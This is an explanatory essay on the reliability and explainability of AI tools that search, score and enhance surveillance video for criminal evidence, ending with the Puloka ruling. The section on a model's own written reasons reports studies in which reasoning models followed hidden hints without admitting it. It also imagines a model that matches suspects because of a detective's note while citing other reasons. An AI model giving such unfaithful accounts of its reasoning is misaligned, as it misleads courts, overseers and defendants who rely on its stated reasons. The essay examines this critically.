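Park and colleagues roughly measured how well a system they built from ready-made components could find people in surveillance video. It answered 72 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly when the question described the person in words, but only 60.5 percent when the question came with a picture of the person instead, as it often would in an investigation. These scores reflect the whole system, including the model that writes the answer, so they cannot replace a false match rate for re-identification on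 the cameras in a particular case.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose the police extend the burglary search to cameras across the city, and the tracker produces 200,000 tracks. The man on camera 7 appears in three of them. The tool wrongly matches 0.1 percent of other people's tracks to him and finds 90 percent of his own. Over many searches like this one, the average result would be:

| | Tool flags the track | Tool does not flag it |
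|---|---|---|
| The man's 3 tracks | 2.7 | 0.3 |
| The other 199,997 tracks | about 200 | about 199,797 |

The *false match rate* is the share of comparisons between different people that the software wrongly calls a match, here 0.1 percent. The *miss rate* is the share of true appearances it fails to flag, here 10 percent. Researchers often report *recall*, the share of true appearances it does flag, here 90 percent. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 2.7 out of 202.7, or about 1.3 percent.

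A witness could truthfully tell the jury that the tool wrongly matches only one in a thousand tracks of other people. A juror might then conclude that a flagged track is 99.9 percent certain to show the burglar. The real figure is 1.3 percent, because 199,997 of the tracks showed other people and only three showed the burglar. With 20,000 tracks, the same tool would make about 20 false flags, and 12 percent of its flags would be right.

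A second fact can greatly raise precision, the share of flagged tracks that are correct. Suppose the man on camera 7 limps, his limp shows in all his tracks, and one in a hundred of the wrongly flagged people also limps. If a detective watches every flagged track and keeps only those with a limp, about two false flags will remain beside the 2.7 true ones, a precision of 57 percent. If all of the man's tracks also fit the burglar's known escape route, but only one in fifty of the remaining wrong tracks does, precision rises to over 98 percent.

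The second fact must be independent of what the tool already used. A grey rucksack adds almost nothing, because it helped the tool select these tracks. If 80 percent of the false flags show one, 160 false flags remain, and precision rises only from 1.3 to 1.7 percent. The same problem arises when a detective thinks the flagged man looks like the burglar, since the tool is most likely to confuse people who look alike.

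A confidence score solves the problem only if it is *calibrated*, meaning it matches how often the output is right. Of the links with a calibrated score of 0.93, 93 percent would be correct. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that face similarity scores are not probabilities of a match. Each developer chooses its own scale, and some scales run from 300 to 10,000.

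*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) compares two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 algorithm scored the pair at 0.41, a strong match because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high. A 2014 algorithm from another company gave the pair a higher score, 0.56, but about one in 500 pairs of different people reach that score, and the match failed. The 0.93 that links cameras 7 and 31 is just as hard to interpret on its own. Even a calibrated score may be wrong in a new search if true matches are much rarer there than in the cases the developer used to calibrate it.

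### Face search

A face search turns one picture of a face into an embedding and compares it with every face in a gallery, such as a police force's custody photographs. In an investigation, the tool usually returns a fixed number of the most similar faces for someone to review. If the person pictured is not in the gallery, the tool still returns that list, and every face on it is wrong. When the search runs automatically, it reports only faces that score above a threshold. The Marshall Project describes a private network of 200 cameras in New Orleans that sent police officers live alerts about people on wanted lists.

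A very small false match rate can be misleading when the gallery is large. In a gallery of 12 million people, a tool that wrongly matches one pair in a million would return about twelve false matches in an average search. NIST, which tests face search algorithms for the US government, therefore also measures how often a search for someone absent from the gallery returns anyone above the threshold. Biometric Update's *NEC facial recognition takes top score in half of latest NIST 1N* explains that NIST's ranking holds this rate at 3 in 1,000 searches and compares how many people the algorithms miss.

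The best algorithms do very well by this measure. NEC's algorithm had an error rate of 0.07 percent on 12 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* (April 2025). IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced a top result of its own in August 2026.

Grother, who works at NIST, says that face search will succeed every time if the algorithm is recent and among the best, and the gallery holds a photograph of the person that is not too old. The search picture must also be unmanipulated and have only limited quality problems, and the person must not be a twin. Identical twins make up about 0.7 percent of Americans. To show how far the technology has come, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people. Ten current algorithms ranked it first with a high score, even when the search photograph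 showed him in full profile. They still struggled with a few pictures, and a search with one of them did not return the portrait among the first 50 results.

CCTV often fails the condition on picture quality. Cameras point down from ceilings, and a face across the street may cover only a few dozen pixels. Grother shows that turning the head increases both misses and false matches, and that a very small, coarse picture can score highly against a different person. The errors on mugshots therefore cannot be used to estimate the errors on the footage from camera 7. NIST's separate evaluation of people who are not cooperating with the camera is a closer comparison.

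### Differences between demographic groups

NIST tests for demographic differences by searching high-quality photographs of visa applicants against border photographs of about 350,000 people, using region of birth as a substitute for ethnicity. One algorithm returned false positives about 200 times as often for East Asian women, and about 19 times as often for West African women, as for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, the false positive rates differed by a factor of three at most.

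The gallery's make-up explains only part of this. It held 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which gave the algorithm more chances to make a mistake. But it held fewer than half as many West African women. If nearly all false matches are between women of the same group, the first algorithm confused two East Asian women roughly 60 times as often as two Eastern European women, and two West African women roughly 50 times as often.

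Grother reports false match rates for pairs of photographs, which do not depend on gallery size. At one fixed threshold, an algorithm wrongly matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland, and about one in 1,550 pairs born in Ghana. An overall false match rate can therefore be accurate and still badly understate the risk of a false match for a particular defendant. If the rate in the search of 200,000 tracks were ten times higher, the tool would produce about 2,000 false flags, and 0.13 percent of its flags would be correct.

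Raising the threshold for everyone reduces false matches but makes the tool miss more people. Choosing a better algorithm may avoid this trade-off. In 2019, NIST found that the algorithms with the most even false positive rates across groups in searches were also among the most accurate. It warned that false positives in searches could lead to false accusations. Miss rates also differ between groups, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* notes that they depend strongly on image quality. All these tests used far better images than most CCTV provides, and none covered re-identification by clothing.

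### Searching for events and written descriptions

Some tools detect actions rather than people. *Policing in the AI era* (Brunette, 2025) describes software that developers train on a particular behaviour, such as entering a secure area. Anomaly detection software instead checks a short clip for anything unusual and returns a score or a yes or no. Its errors depend partly on what counts as unusual, since running is normal in a park but may not be in a bank.

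In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) tested how well Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, flags anomalies in clips of one to three seconds from two surveillance datasets. With one general instruction, every flag on the first dataset was right, but the model found only 4.5 percent of the clips with anomalies. When the researchers added a list of events to look for, such as fighting and theft, it found 53 percent, and 81 percent of its flags were right. On the second dataset, which has sharper pictures, it found only 34 percent in the best setting.

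*Chain-of-Anomaly Thoughts with Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a similar "normality bias" and attributes it partly to training data that consists mostly of safe, ordinary scenes. Newer models may well miss fewer events, but the effect of the list matters to investigators because they can only list events they have thought of.

Vision-language models, which take in pictures and text and produce text, let users search video in ordinary words. In Park and colleagues' system, one model turns the query and every clip into embeddings, and the system retrieves the three clips whose embeddings are closest to the query's. A vision-language model then answers a question about those clips, and its answer can fluently describe something that never happened.

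The system answered 66 percent of the test questions correctly but was poor at identifying when events happened. To measure this, Park and colleagues divided the overlap between the system's interval and the true one by the total time the two covered. The average was 13.6 percent, about the score of two one-minute intervals that overlap by 14 seconds. In one example, the question was about a moment that did not exist, and their system correctly found nothing while another model gave a time for it.

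In *VESSI*, Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues (2026) tested four small, freely available models on real surveillance videos of crimes. They labelled 5,909 frames by eye as showing the crime or not, then compared these labels with the models' answers.

| Model | Crime frames flagged | Other frames wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 25% | 6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 78% | 55% |
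| InstructBLIP | 95% | 82% |

InstructBLIP misses few crimes because it flags almost every frame. Qwen2.5-VL looks much more useful on a test set in which 40 percent of frames showed a crime, since about 72 percent of its flags were right. If only one frame in a thousand showed a crime, the same error rates would mean that about 0.4 percent of its flags were right.

That estimate may be too pessimistic, because every frame without a crime came from a video that included a crime, often from a similar scene. In a separate test on 50 ordinary videos, Qwen2.5-VL flagged 0.07 percent of frames. At that rate, again assuming that one frame in a thousand shows a crime, about 27 percent of its flags would be right. The rate of false flags differed about ninetyfold between the two kinds of footage, so a single published figure is little help in judging a tool unless the test footage resembles the footage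 in the case.

The wording of the question also affected the results. When the researchers asked whether a frame showed something that could be interpreted as the crime, LLaVA returned "uncertain" for 80 percent of frames. With that wording, it detected only 17 percent of the crime frames, compared with an average of 41 percent across three wordings.

### What the software leaves out

A detective who opens a false flag can often see the mistake, but finding a miss requires watching footage that the tool did not flag. In the burglary, if each of the thirty flags covers two minutes, the detective watches one hour of footage and leaves 239 hours unwatched.

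The most direct evidence comes from Keita and colleagues, who ran OmniEye on 1,000 police body-worn camera recordings from Rochester, New York. The software labelled each window of footage "Boring", "Could be interesting" or "Must absolutely watch", and put about two thirds of them in "Boring". Two trained reviewers then judged 500 windows without seeing the labels.

One reviewer marked 278 windows as worth reviewing. The software had labelled 147 of them "Boring", including 42 of the 90 to which this reviewer gave high priority. The other reviewer marked only 59 windows, of which the software had labelled about 26 "Boring". The reviewers disagreed widely about what was worth seeing, but skipping the "Boring" windows would have lost roughly half of what either wanted to see.

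The software was more useful for deciding what to watch first. The first reviewer rated 60 percent of the 25 windows with the highest anomaly scores as high priority, compared with 18 percent of all 500 windows. Keita and colleagues therefore use the categories only to order the footage, and consider them unsafe as a filter. But a police force under pressure could easily end up using them as a filter, by watching from the top of the list until time runs out.

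In Cavasin and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL processed the videos in about 15 percent of their playing time but flagged nothing in a third of the crime videos. Its misses varied by type of crime, as it flagged at least one frame in 79 percent of burglary videos but only 23 percent of shooting videos.

Searching written descriptions can also miss evidence that the descriptions leave out. OmniEye describes each window before anyone has asked a question, and later searches that text. If the description covers an argument on the pavement but omits the man with a rucksack who walks past, a search for the rucksack may not retrieve the window. OmniEye runs the model again on the pictures and sound before it cites a window, which helps against invented descriptions, but it rechecks only the windows that the search has retrieved. Park and colleagues found that answers based only on machine-written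 captions were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for the dataset's original reference captions.

Even a tool that never missed a match could leave out footage that clears the accused, because it flags only what the detective searched for. If the search was for a man with a grey rucksack, the tool would correctly leave out a recording of someone else trying the jeweller's door at one o'clock, or of the owner carrying boxes out at midnight, though either might help the defence.

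Watching a random sample of the unflagged footage gives some protection against misses. If someone checks 300 randomly chosen minutes and finds nothing relevant, they can conclude with about 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the minutes contain anything relevant. But 1 percent of 239 hours is more than two hours, and the decisive event may last ten seconds. The police could also have an officer with a similar build and rucksack walk past the same cameras many times at the same hour, and count how often the tool flags the officer. This would estimate the miss rate for the detective's query under the conditions of the case, though not for events that nobody thought to search for.

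## What counts as an explanation of a machine's output

Error rates describe how a tool performs over many clips, but a defendant will usually want to know why it picked out his. Take the clip from camera 31, in which a man unlocks his own front door. The tool flagged it as showing the burglar from camera 7, with a score of 0.93. A court that asks for an explanation of this flag might have any of these questions in mind:

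- How does the tool work? An expert can describe the embeddings, the similarity score and the threshold without ever opening the clip.
- Why did it flag this clip? The answer has to name whatever in the two recordings produced the 0.93, perhaps the rucksack, or perhaps the glare of a similar street lamp.
- How often is it wrong? Someone has to run it on pairs of recordings for which they already know the true answer.
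- Would anyone else get the same result? They would need the same files, settings and version of the software.

Even complete access to the software may not show why it flagged a clip. Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, distinguish software that is opaque because its maker claims a trade secret from software that is opaque because its calculations are too complex. A court can order the maker to disclose the software, but disclosure does not make the calculations less complex. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, likewise separate transparency, meaning that the developer shares the model's formula, from interpretability, meaning that a person can follow it. New York City's program for analysing DNA mixtures was secret but not especially complex. After a federal judge ordered the city to disclose the code, experts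 read it and found serious flaws.

An explanation of why the tool flagged the clip is faithful if it states what determined the output, not just a plausible reason for it. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways an explanation can fail: giving reasons that played no part, and leaving out reasons that did. Omissions are harder to spot. For example, an explanation might correctly cite the rucksack, which raised the score a little, but omit the street lamp, which raised it a lot.

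### Models that a person can follow

A person can follow the actual steps an interpretable model takes from input to output. Such models are easiest to build when the input is a table of facts. Garrett and Rudin give a complete model for predicting whether someone will be rearrested within two years. It predicts rearrest if the person has more than three prior crimes, is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. This rule was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial product that may use up to 137 inputs. A defendant can check the rule against his own record in a minute.

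A similar score sheet for clip 31 might give three points for a grey rucksack, two for a limp and two for a matching height. A lawyer could see that the rucksack accounted for three of the seven points and ask how many people own one. But software would first have to find the rucksack and estimate the height from pixels, and developers normally use a neural network for this, whose steps nobody can follow. The score sheet still helps, because anyone can check the clip to see whether the object scored as a rucksack is actually a bin bag.

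Some interpretable image models find parts of a new picture that resemble parts of their training pictures, and base their answer on those resemblances. Garrett and Rudin describe a 2019 experiment by Chaofan Chen and colleagues in which such a network identified birds as accurately as uninterpretable networks did. It could show, for instance, that it had recognised a red-bellied woodpecker by its bright red cap. For clip 31, such a model would display the strap and the jacket hem beside the parts of the camera 7 footage that they matched.

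The method's weakness is that the network measures resemblance in its own embeddings. A juror who sees two straps side by side will assume that the straps caused the match, but the network may have responded to the grain that cheap cameras add at night. A looser version of the method is weaker still, because a program looks up the training pictures whose embeddings are closest to the clip's only after an ordinary network has given its answer. Those pictures may look persuasive, but nothing shows that they determined the output.

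### Heat maps

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. Some programs calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others hide each part of the picture in turn and record how far the score drops. On clip 31, the map might highlight the rucksack or, more worryingly, the door frame.

Maps can expose faults of this kind. In *From understanding to justifying*, Durán, van der Vloed and colleagues (2024) cite the standard example of such a fault, a model that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. But a map shows only which part of the image influenced the output. If it highlights the rucksack, the tool may have matched the rucksack's colour, its shape or the way it hangs. Garrett and Rudin add that maps often just highlight edges, and look much the same whether the prediction was right or wrong.

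In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained network's learned parameters with random numbers and drew the maps again. They randomised either the whole network, at once or layer by layer, or a single layer. A randomised network has lost what it learned, so a map that reflects the learning should change a great deal. They also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels and compared those maps with the maps from properly trained networks.

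*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, are independent of the model's parameters and its training data. Their maps looked good because they traced outlines, as a simple edge detector would. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both checks to object detectors. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the randomisation check to an image model with built-in maps, and the maps changed substantially, as they should.

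*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that whether a method passes the 2018 checks depends on the images used. Even guided backpropagation passed on images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper also notes that researchers generally do not know what the correct map is. Expert testimony that a method passed the checks therefore rules out one gross failure but little else.

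### Explaining video, and testing the explanation

Explaining a label on a video also involves identifying which frames influenced it. Suppose the tool also labels clip 31 "man unlocks door". It may have recognised a hand turning, or only a man standing near a door, which would fit a visitor or a burglar just as well. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Disentangling Where and When*, argue that an ordinary heat map cannot distinguish these cases, and propose two maps instead. One marks the important pixels and blurs the rest. The other marks the important frames and replaces the rest with copies of the nearest important frame, which stops the motion. A program then searches for small maps that preserve the model's answer.

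The maps were evaluated with a deletion test, which removes the material rated most important first and tracks the model's confidence. If the ratings are faithful, confidence should fall quickly. In most comparisons on three sets of everyday actions, confidence fell faster with these maps than with those from rival methods, and the maps were about a fifth of the size of the strongest rival's.

The separation was less clean than the two maps suggest. Once the search settled, the object label influenced the map of frames about 1.2 times as strongly as the action label did, so a lawyer who takes that map to show only when the action took place would be reading too much into it.

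Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, address a distortion that can't be seen by looking at an explanation map. The video model they studied processes each clip forwards and backwards, and on the backward pass the opening frame comes last, just before the model produces its answer. A frame can therefore seem important because of its position alone. They partly correct for this by estimating how much any content at that position could have contributed. They also compare explanation methods with two controls that ignore the content, one marking the centre of the picture and the other marking random places. People tend to film with the action in the middle, so a method that can't beat the centre control explains very little.

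*Orthogonal Ensembles and Tested Explanations for Performer-Independent Body-Motion Emotion Recognition* (2026) found that software for recognising emotions from body movement gave a faithful explanation of which body parts mattered to its output, but not of which moments mattered. The study compared performance when the material ranked most important was hidden first with performance when the least important was hidden first. For body parts, the gap averaged 0.124 on a scale from 0 to 1 and was positive in all ten rounds of testing. For moments in time, the gap was 0.002, meaning that hiding the "important" frames did no more damage than hiding the others.

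One frame would still have had the highest rating, and an expert could have shown it to a jury as the decisive moment. Showing that a map stays the same when someone adds noise to the video would not help much, because a map that always traces outlines is also very stable.

A technician can run a deletion test on a single flag. Suppose the map marks the rucksack in clip 31. The technician blurs the rucksack in every frame and the score falls from 0.93 to 0.48, while blurring an equal area of wall lowers it only to 0.91. This is good evidence that the rucksack affected the score. If both blurs lower the score to 0.85, the map has failed the test. Even a good result needs some caution, because blurred pictures are unlike most of the network's training images, and part of the drop may come from that difference.

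### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a technician might recolour a man's rucksack from grey to red, run the tool again and get a score of 0.52, below the tool's threshold of 0.80. The court would then learn that the tool would not have flagged the man if his rucksack had been red. The method requires only the ability to run the model, not access to its internal workings, and its result is easy to understand.

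But many counterfactuals are usually true at once. A different jacket, a darker street or a shorter man might each have pulled the score below the threshold, and whoever chooses which one to present can make the flag look sensible or absurd. The network may also respond to traces left by editing the video. Finally, a counterfactual describes the tool's output and doesn't establish who was there, since the man would have been the same person with a red rucksack.

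### Scores turned into likelihood ratios

An examiner can convert a similarity score such as 0.93 into a likelihood ratio, which a court can use. The ratio is how many times more probable the score is if both recordings show the same person than if they show two different people from the relevant population. Durán and colleagues, some of whom work at the Netherlands Forensic Institute, describe the procedure for faces. The examiner collects pairs of images with the same lighting, angle and resolution as those in the case, runs the tool on them, and compares how often same-person and different-person pairs produce the score in question.

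Suppose 6 percent of same-person pairs score between 0.92 and 0.94, and 0.05 percent of different-person pairs do:

likelihood ratio = 6 ÷ 0.05 = 120

The odds that the man on camera 31 is the burglar also depend on the other evidence, so a likelihood ratio of 120 does not make them 120 to 1. If the other evidence leaves 1,000 equally likely men, including him, the ratio raises the probability that he is the burglar from 0.1 percent to about 11 percent.

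The calculation doesn't explain why the tool gave 0.93, and it depends heavily on the examiner's choice of comparison footage. Suppose the examiner used brighter recordings than those from camera 7. If different-person pairs in footage as dark as camera 7's reach that score band 0.5 percent of the time, the true ratio is 12 and the probability that the man is the person in the footage is about 1 percent. Durán and colleagues warn that overlooking a relevant condition can make the ratio too high or too low.

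### Reasons in the model's own words

A vision-language model can write reasons for a flag, for instance that both men carry a grey rucksack on the left shoulder and limp on the right leg. This is the easiest explanation here to follow, but the text is another output of the model, not a record of the calculation that produced the flag.

*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several tests that alter a model's written reasoning to see whether its answer depends on it. If the model gives the same answer when researchers remove the reasoning or replace it with meaningless filler, it may not have needed the reasoning. If they insert an error, a model that relies on its reasoning should give a wrong answer. If they reword the reasoning without changing its meaning, the answer should stay the same.

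In another test, researchers add a hint suggesting an answer to a question, find the cases in which the model follows it, and count how often the written reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in 2025 experiments by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, mentioned relying on the hint less than 20 percent of the time. The same could happen in a police investigation if a detective uploaded the two clips with a note that the suspect lives at the house on camera 31. The model might follow the note but write only about the rucksack and the limp, and nobody reading its reasons would learn that the note determined its answer.

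Other results are more encouraging. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models gave substantially more faithful reasoning than ordinary models, although the comparison used only one kind of hint and one set of exam questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right, but also that some models keep writing long after their answer is settled. A model probably needs few written steps to judge whether two pictures show the same man, so I expect its reasoning on this task to be among the less faithful.

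Most of these experiments also used written questions and outdated models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current video tools.

*Position* (2026), an essay on making language models more self-consistent, describes a test that would suit a single case. The tester changes the factors listed as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. For example, a model's explanation for a match might rely on the rucksack in clip 31. If a technician erases the rucksack and the model's confidence in the match stays the same, but its explanation now relies on the shoes, the court should disregard the model's stated reasons.

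### Logs and documentation

A full log lets another person repeat the search, and it can also expose mistakes that have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. Garrett and Rudin report that Broward County in Florida apparently spent years using the COMPAS score meant for parole to assess defendants before trial. Anyone who checked a record of which model had produced each score would have seen the error.

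Documentation also covers the tool's training data, its test results and the conditions in which it is known to fail. Neither kind of record shows why the tool flagged clip 31. Repeating the search may produce a score of 0.93 every time, even if the man in the clip is not the person sought.

### The right to a glass box

Brandon Garrett is a law professor and Cynthia Rudin a computer scientist who builds interpretable models, both at Duke University. They argue that defendants should have a right to "glass box" AI, their term for interpretable models, and that the government should need something like a compelling interest to use any other kind. They want legislation to cover most police investigations as well as trials, so the rule would apply even when police used a system's flag only as a lead. They allow for exceptions, such as national security or a future system that performs much better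 than interpretable ones.

They argue partly from cross-examination, since a defence lawyer can question an expert about the factors behind a result only if someone knows what those factors were. They also point to the poor quality of criminal justice data, because a wrong entry is hard to find when nobody can see which entries the model used.

Some scholars do not accept explanations added after the output as a substitute for an interpretable model. Different explanation methods often disagree about the same output, and they tend to be wrong on close decisions, where a court most needs them. Even a wrong explanation can make the system seem more authoritative. Babic and Cohen (2023) call explanations added afterwards "insincere-by-design", but they think choosing an interpretable model means a real loss of performance.

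Garrett and Rudin deny that accuracy has to suffer. In an August 2026 AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, Rudin was still arguing that black boxes are unnecessary. The evidence for this is strong for tabular data but much weaker for video. Garrett and Rudin say that neural networks are currently the best technique for images, and their main example of an interpretable image model identifies birds, which is a different problem from matching strangers in footage of dark streets.

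They also cite a theory that when chance heavily influences an outcome, many models predict it about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple. The theory fits rearrest, which depends on many chance events, better than it fits face matching, where two good photographs either show the same person or do not, and the best algorithms are rarely wrong.

### The case for validation

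In *The opacity myth*, Morrison, Basu and colleagues (2022), who develop forensic software, reject the idea that forensic algorithms are mysterious. They were responding to Swofford and Champod's *Probabilistic reporting and algorithms in forensic science*, an interview study of fifteen people in American criminal justice. Morrison and colleagues object that the interviewers asked a leading question with a false premise when they described algorithms as often being "black boxes" even to their developers. They argue that developers can describe their algorithms exactly, share their data and measure their errors, whereas human experts' perception is more opaque and its accuracy is seldom measured.

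In their view, jurors do not need to understand the method. They need to know whether someone has validated the system, by testing it on examples with known answers, in conditions sufficiently like those of the case, and whether it worked well enough there. An expert should use the best method available, they argue, even if another would be easier to explain.

This defence deals better with the question of how a tool works than with why it flagged a particular clip. Durán and colleagues, who also favour reliability over explanation, concede that researchers cannot say what a deep network's individual parameters represent, or predict how the network will respond to a slightly altered input. They compare a court to someone who takes an umbrella because of the weather forecast, and who needs good reasons to trust the forecasters but does not need to understand meteorology.

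Courts already rely on DNA software that few judges could explain, but this is an imperfect precedent for AI-derived video evidence. Durán and colleagues note that statisticians know exactly what every parameter in the DNA software represents. The precedent therefore supports using methods that jurors do not understand. Using methods whose individual results nobody can explain would be a larger step.

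Durán and colleagues do not think high accuracy is enough either. Their example is a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, whose software sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals with about 90 percent accuracy. An expert could have explained its outputs by pointing to the distance between the eyes or the curve of the nose. But there is no sound theory that faces reveal criminality. The software may also have learned to tell the sources of the photographs apart, since the criminals' photographs came from the police and the others came from the web.

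Durán and colleagues want courts to look at three kinds of support for a machine's output: technical tests, a scientific reason to think the task is possible, and scrutiny by other experts. Face comparison has scientific support, since people recognise each other by their faces every day. Matching by clothing has less, because thousands of people may own the same rucksack. Durán and colleagues admit that there is no agreed way to weigh the three kinds of support, and that their argument would fail if the European right to a fair trial turned out to require explainable methods.

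Both camps support testing. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice (2024), which Garrett directs, says in a presentation that independent testers should try every AI system used in criminal cases on realistic materials. The camps disagree about whether good results are enough.

### A usually accurate tool that is wrong this time

Suppose the burglar wore a courier company's jacket, and the man on camera 31 is an innocent courier in the same jacket. In validation, the tool wrongly matched only one in 1,000 pairs of different people in similar night footage, but none of the people in the test wore matching uniforms.

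The error rate is correct but does not reveal the problem. Under Morrison and colleagues' standard, the tool would need to be tested on people in matching jackets, but only if someone realised that the jacket mattered. An interpretable model could reveal this by showing one company logo beside the other. The defence could then ask for a test on 500 pairs of different couriers to measure how much the jacket mattered. If the tool wrongly matched 60 of them, its false match rate for this case would be 12 percent.

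Garrett and Rudin point out that Rule 702 requires an expert to have applied the method reliably in the particular case. But interpretability does not always help establish this. If the burglar and an innocent man happen to have the same build and walk and wear similar ordinary jackets, a glass-box system will give accurate and sensible reasons for a false match. The error rate at least shows the court that such coincidences happen, and evidence from outside the software, such as bus camera footage of the innocent man elsewhere, may reveal this one.

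### A persuasive explanation that is unfaithful

Suppose a vision-language model matched the two men because of the detective's note, but wrote that they share a limp. Garrett and Rudin would disregard the written reasons and presume against using the model at all. Supporters of validation would also disregard the reasons, but would ask for the model's error rate.

That rate could be misleading too. If the testers gave the model clips without notes, they measured a different use of the tool. If they added notes that were always correct, the model could have scored well just by following them, much as Wu and Zhang's software could have by recognising police photographs. A proper test would include wrong notes and measure how often the model repeated their mistakes.

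When the prosecution offers a match as proof, the tool should at least have been validated in conditions like those of the case, because even a faithful explanation does not show how often the same reasons lead to a false match. An explanation that has passed a deletion or counterfactual test on the clip itself is useful mainly for showing what else to validate. Untested written reasons deserve no weight, however sensible they sound. All of these checks involve running the tool again on altered or additional footage, so they are of little use to a defendant who cannot get access to the tool.

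## Footage that software has enhanced, compiled or generated

The software discussed so far finds or scores footage, but software can also change what jurors see. In the burglary case, the detective used a program to sharpen a face from the alley camera and join six clips into one video. Courts have long accepted some changes of this kind, but others produce images of things that may never have been there.

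### Adjusting pixels and predicting them

Cropping a clip discards recorded pixels, and brightening it changes every pixel by a fixed rule. Such edits can mislead, since bringing out the shadows may lose detail in the middle tones, but anyone with the original can repeat the edit and see what it did.

Enlarging a picture requires pixels that the camera never recorded. SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* (2022) describes three conventional formulas for filling them in, which is called interpolation. Nearest neighbour copies an adjacent pixel, bilinear interpolation calculates a value from four surrounding pixels, and bicubic interpolation uses sixteen. Nearest neighbour preserves edges but can make a curved object look square. The other two produce more natural-looking pictures but introduce some blur or a faint halo. None of the three adds detail.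 Two analysts who apply the same formula to the same file should get much the same picture.

American courts generally accept this kind of processing. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) lists a Montana federal ruling from 2022 that treated enhanced stills as accurate copies of the original. But judges sometimes want the processing explained. In Kyle Rittenhouse's 2021 murder trial in Wisconsin, the judge would not let prosecutors use an iPad to zoom in on video unless they could explain how it filled in the extra pixels.

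A trained enhancement model predicts the detail missing from an image. Developers typically give it many pairs of sharp and degraded pictures and adjust it until it can predict the sharp one from the degraded one. Given a blurred face, it produces eyelashes and skin texture typical of its training pictures, whether or not the camera recorded any trace of them.

### Why several sharp pictures fit one blur

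Suppose the burglar is carrying something that covers only two pixels of the alley camera's picture, side by side. Each pixel records the average brightness of the small area it covers. On a scale from 0 for black to 100 for white, both read 50. A program then enlarges the picture four times in each direction, so that each recorded pixel becomes a block of sixteen. Here are two sharp pictures that fit the recording, with # for black and a dot for white:

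```
Crowbar      Phone
########     ..####..
########     ..####..
........     ..####..
........     ..####..
```

In both pictures, half of each block is black, so each block averages 50. Even if every new pixel had to be pure black or pure white, more than 165 million pictures would match the two recorded pixels. Most are speckle that a trained model would avoid, but the recorded pixels are equally consistent with the crowbar and the phone. The model will tend to draw whichever better suits its training pictures and the rest of the scene, and either will look equally sharp. Conventional interpolation would leave a grey smear, which at least shows the jury how little the camera recorded.

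In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, Resch cites a 2024 proof that the minimum uncertainty of a restoration model grows as its pictures become more realistic. For perfectly realistic pictures, that minimum is at least twice the uncertainty inherent in the restoration problem.

The example of the two grey pixels shows a similar doubling. Suppose the crowbar and the phone are equally likely, and their pictures differ in 16 of 32 pixels. A program that blends them into a blurred picture is always wrong by 50 in each of those 16 pixels, for a total squared error of 16 × 50² = 40,000. A program that picks one of the two sharp pictures at random is completely right half the time and wrong by 100 in each of the 16 pixels the other half, so its total squared error averages ½ × 16 × 100² = 80,000, twice that of the blurred picture.

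A program can recover some real detail by combining video frames if the object shifts by a fraction of a pixel between them, because each frame then averages a slightly different area. But a commercial tool may mix recovered and predicted detail in one picture without marking which is which.

### State v. Puloka

In the leading American ruling on such a tool, the court refused to let a defendant use it. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, charged Joshua Puloka with murdering three people in 2021: his opponent in a bar fight and two bystanders. Puloka said he had tried to calm the fight, had to fire in self-defence and had killed all three unintentionally.

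A bystander had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone, and the blurred, low-resolution video was already in evidence. The defence also wanted to show the jury a version that its expert had enhanced with Topaz Video AI, a commercial program, and processed further in Adobe Premiere Pro.

Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka* gives the fullest account of the testimony. The defence expert, Brian Racherbaeumer, was a film-maker who had worked with video since 1993 and acknowledged having no forensic training. He testified that Topaz made edges smoother and objects sharper. He did not know what videos its developers had trained it on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

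The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He said the enhanced video had about sixteen times as many pixels as the original. Using nearest neighbour to enlarge the original to four times its width and height would add just as many, so the figure is less damaging than it sounds.

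His other points were stronger. The program had changed the shapes and colours of objects, and it had removed information as well as adding it. It had also erased the traces of compression. A phone stores some frames whole and others only as differences from neighbouring frames, and analysts use the traces this leaves to judge whether a detail was recorded at that moment or carried over from another frame.

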